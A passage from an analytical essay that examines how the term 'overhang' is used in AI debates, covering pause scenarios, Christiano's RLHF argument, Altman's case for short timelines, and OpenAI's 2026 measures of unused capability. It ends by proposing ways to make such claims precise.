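Someone then tried to meet that burden with a scenario. Governments pause AI only after it has destroyed a great many jobs, and by then it can almost do AI research by itself. Researchers remain free to improve algorithms, and a modest improvement soon makes the pause impossible to enforce. The commenter replied that this matters only if four things are true:

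- Mass unemployment is by far the likeliest cause of a pause.
- An AI that causes so much unemployment is very close to automating AI research.
- The pause lasts long enough for chips to accumulate.
- It fails before safety researchers have made real progress.

The commenter thought this combination improbable. The other person considered the first two conditions fairly likely and was much less confident about the others. If "fairly likely" means 80% and "much less confident" means 30%, with each figure assuming the earlier conditions hold, the probability of all four is about 6%. The commenter also asked how the same world would fare better without a pause, and anyone proposing an overhang scenario has to answer that too.

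### Capacity that others can use

The defenders' simplest reply is that a developer who holds back doesn't remove the capacity. In the 2023 discussion, a participant argued that individuals who step aside slow progress only slightly and leave an overhang to somebody nearly as competent. That person would take some care, but rapid progress would make it less effective. The participant accepted that adequate regulation would be different, because it slows everyone, but thought getting everybody to pass up such opportunities would be harder than making AI safe.

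This gives the argument a plausible trigger, since competitors want the market, but it also weakens premise 3. Suppose a careful lab stops and a rival six months behind carries on. At fourfold growth a year, the rival is 0.3 orders of magnitude behind in compute and catches up in half a year at its usual pace. No unused capacity has accumulated, so there's no jump. The remaining worry is that a less careful company now has the most advanced AI, which would be just as worrying if unused capacity never built up.

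If nearly everybody stops, capacity does accumulate, but no rival is using it in the meantime. The two worries combine only in intermediate cases, such as when a treaty holds for years and one country then breaks it. Anyone worried about that case should say so, because it calls for better monitoring of the treaty, while the case of the careful lab doesn't.

Christiano's argument concerns techniques that researchers hold back. Some people in AI safety objected to research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They feared that the work would make AI more profitable and so speed up dangerous progress. Christiano replied that avoiding RLHF would also create an overhang. In a passage quoted in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a critique by the AI safety company Conjecture, he predicts that people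 would then underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake.

He made a similar argument about agents built from language models. If these agents are weak only because almost nobody has invested in them, the easy improvements pile up like "dry tinder" until the incentives to invest grow.

Christiano's argument is more complete than most because it explains both what triggers the rebound and why it is fast. People notice what existing models can do, and money then rushes into improvements that are easy to make. He claimed that such effects take back most of the delay's benefits, not that the rebound cancels the whole delay. If avoiding RLHF delayed advanced AI by ten months and the rebound took back eight, the world would gain two months, but the change would be more abrupt.

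He was also not recommending faster progress for its own sake. A critic described his view as saying that preventing overhangs offsets the harm of acceleration. Another participant objected to the word "offset", arguing that the overhang only makes the side effects of safety research less bad than they first appear, and that the research still needs some other benefit to be worthwhile.

Conjecture answered that there is no clear line between eliminating a capability overhang and discovering new capabilities. A stricter definition could draw one by holding the model's parameters fixed, so that a better prompt or harness only reveals what the model could already do, as with the two scores on ARC-AGI-3. RLHF changes the parameters, so this definition would count its gains as new capabilities. Christiano would probably count them as eliminating an overhang, since RLHF usually takes far less compute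 than the original training. Conjecture also warned that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher reasons this way.

ChatGPT is the obvious test case, and both sides can cite it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, presents the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as progress towards models that are easier to steer. OpenAI trained both with RLHF. In *AI for self empowerment*, OpenAI recalls being shocked by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT. So people had underestimated language models, as Christiano argued, but releasing the technique brought the abrupt change at once. Nobody knows whether a later release would have caused a greater shock.

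### Advice in both directions

Altman used the word "overhang" to argue for building AGI sooner. In 2023 he wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and a slow takeoff would leave more time to adapt and to solve safety problems by experiment. He also expected that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

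All four premises appear in outline: chips accumulate before AGI arrives, AGI's arrival is the trigger, a large stock of chips makes takeoff fast, and a fast takeoff leaves too little time for safety work. The weak point is the assumption that there would be fewer chips if AGI arrived earlier.

Critics reply that the rush to build AGI creates the capacity. The participant who called the bridge flimsy pointed out that developers had to learn to use large amounts of compute well, and that chipmakers had begun to design products around large models. Each of these advances removes a barrier that would have slowed a sudden scale-up later. A more recent critic called the argument close to indefensible now that AI has accelerated chip production so much, and others pointed to the nuclear plants that companies are restarting to power data centres.

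A race can bring AGI sooner and still leave a larger overhang if it also makes the stock of AI chips grow faster. Suppose that without a race the stock grows 1.5-fold a year and AGI arrives in ten years. The stock is then 58 times today's. If a race brings AGI in five years but makes the stock grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock reaches 98 times today's, and the earlier AGI has more hardware to spread across. In this example, Altman is right only if the race keeps growth below 2.25-fold a year. These numbers are invented, and they ignore changes in how much compute AGI needs.

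Even if reaching AGI earlier did make takeoff slower, it would leave fewer years to prepare. If AGI in five years led to a two-year takeoff, and AGI in ten years led to a one-year takeoff, the earlier date would add one year during takeoff but remove five before it. That would be better only if researchers learned more from one year with nearly superhuman models than from five years with weaker ones. Some safety researchers believe they would, but the size of the overhang isn't evidence for this.

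Other critics use Altman's concept and accept that the danger is real, but they think the compute overhang is already so large that hurrying can't prevent it. They conclude that the overhang is no reason to build AGI sooner. Christiano and the critic of OpenAI's strategy used similar images but gave opposite advice. Christiano described low investment as leaving tinder lying around. The critic wrote that progress itself leaves behind "digital fissile material", and wanted companies to build and publish less.

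### Untapped benefits

By January 2026, OpenAI was using "capability overhang" to mean unused AI capability that it wanted people to start using as soon as possible. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To estimate the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while it works on an answer, for subscribers to ChatGPT's $20 Plus plan.

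| Reference level | Compared with | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user (95th percentile) | Median user | 7x | 0.8 |
| Average OpenAI employee | Typical Plus user | 15x | 1.2 |
| Leading countries, per user | Lagging countries | 3x | 0.5 |

OpenAI admits that this proxy is imperfect, because no user's habits show the most that the tools can do. A bigger problem is that heavy users are by definition those who use more than the median, so this overhang will exist as long as people differ. If everybody used ten times as many reasoning tokens, the ratio would still be 7. OpenAI warns that the overhang "will not disappear on its own", but hardly any policy would eliminate it when it is measured this way. The ratio also measures effort instead of benefit, so a person who gets a good answer from one short question appears to be missing out.

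The same report has figures that could fall to zero. Among active users of ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. These don't measure lost value either, since some people don't need data analysis, but a training programme could visibly lower them.

This use relies on only the first of the argument's four premises. OpenAI wants to provide the trigger itself, through courses and agreements with governments, and worries that people will take up the capacity too slowly. The danger Osborne sees is that countries will fall behind and be unable to catch up. The remedy is to use more AI, which OpenAI sells. Altman's 2023 argument, which treated unused capacity as a hazard rather than a missed opportunity, also suited the company's business.

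*Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, falls somewhere between these. It starts with a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that he could be ten times more powerful as a programmer if he properly combined the tools of the past year, and that failing to do so felt like a "skill issue". The post applies Jones's idea to this gap and suggests that people at the cutting edge are trying to catch up with roughly tenfold gains that depend only on the user. It also quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who said the tool had written every line of the 259 changes he had made to its own code in a month. It notes that Cherny has an incentive to promote the tool.

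Replies were mixed. One programmer agreed that there was an overhang, because just asking Claude Code to review its own work made the results much better. The programmer thought the larger obstacle was that companies had designed their routines for a world without AI agents and would need a long time to invent new routines. Another had just watched Claude Code fail to design a small feature and then, when given a correct plan, leave out the crucial step.

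Skill probably doesn't explain all of the tenfold gap. In October 2025 Karpathy called the output of such models "slop" and preferred to use them for autocomplete. In February 2026 he said that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", and credited better models (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). *November Inflection* (2026) likewise dates the change to the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November, when a modest improvement pushed models over what Willison called "an invisible capability line".

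If that is right, the reference level jumped before users had time to catch up. Suppose that perfect use of the tools would have doubled a programmer's output in October and multiplied it by ten in December. For someone who got nothing out of them in either month, the gap, measured in base-10 logarithms, grew from 0.3 to 1.0, and the increase of 0.7 came from the new models.

The episode is also fair evidence that a small improvement can trigger a large change in use. It is less clear whether the change outran people's ability to adapt. Karpathy felt left behind, but the slow routines that the first programmer described would also slow the spread of the tools. The post hints at a danger. AI companies use coding agents to build better coding agents, so people there who learn to use them well could speed up AI research. OpenAI's reports on the capability overhang don't mention this possibility.

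### Three remedies

One remedy is to drop the word, as *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends to anyone who won't define it. This loses little if the replacement is specific. "Google could afford a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's" is as short as most claims of overhang and much clearer. But a vague replacement, such as "there's a lot of room for rapid improvement", is no better than "there's an overhang". Writers who drop the word also still have to discuss people who use it.

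Another option is to fix a single meaning. Stein-Perlman suggested one in 2023, but less than three years later OpenAI was using the word for how people use ChatGPT. Fixing a meaning also wouldn't change what the word means in older texts. Even a perfect definition would make only premise 1 precise, and readers might then take the remaining premises for granted because the term sounded so technical.

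The most laborious remedy is to state the quantity, actor, time, baseline and trigger each time the term is used. Even partial definitions help readers see where uses of the term conflict. In January 2026, OpenAI defined the capability overhang in three different ways within a few days, and readers can see that the definitions conflict because the company stated them.

Take the claim "A pause would create a dangerous overhang." One way to fill in the blanks, using the earlier estimates for a three-year cap, is this:

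| Blank | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Effective compute of the largest training run |
| Actor | The best-funded lab |
| Time | Six months |
| Baseline | The largest run the lab could then carry out with known methods |
| Trigger | Governments completely lift a three-year cap on the largest runs |

The claim becomes that if governments cap the largest training runs for three years and then lift the cap completely, the best-funded lab could within six months train a model with about 850 times the effective compute of any model from before the cap.

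People can now dispute the assumptions behind the 850-fold figure. It assumes that the lab's budget for a single run doubles every year during the cap. If the budget stays flat, the jump falls to about 107-fold. If the pause stops all AI research and investment, the jump is at most 2.5-fold. The original sentence covered all of these cases, even though the largest jump is at least 340 times the smallest.

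The rewritten claim no longer contains the word "dangerous", which doesn't fit in any of the five blanks. To put it back, the speaker has to defend premises 3 and 4. OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it. If a model this far beyond its predecessors needed at least as long, a lab could train the model faster than check it, which would be some evidence for premise 3. For premise 4, the speaker would then need a reason to expect that the lab would use or release the model before finishing the tests, and that it would have been more patient if progress had been gradual.
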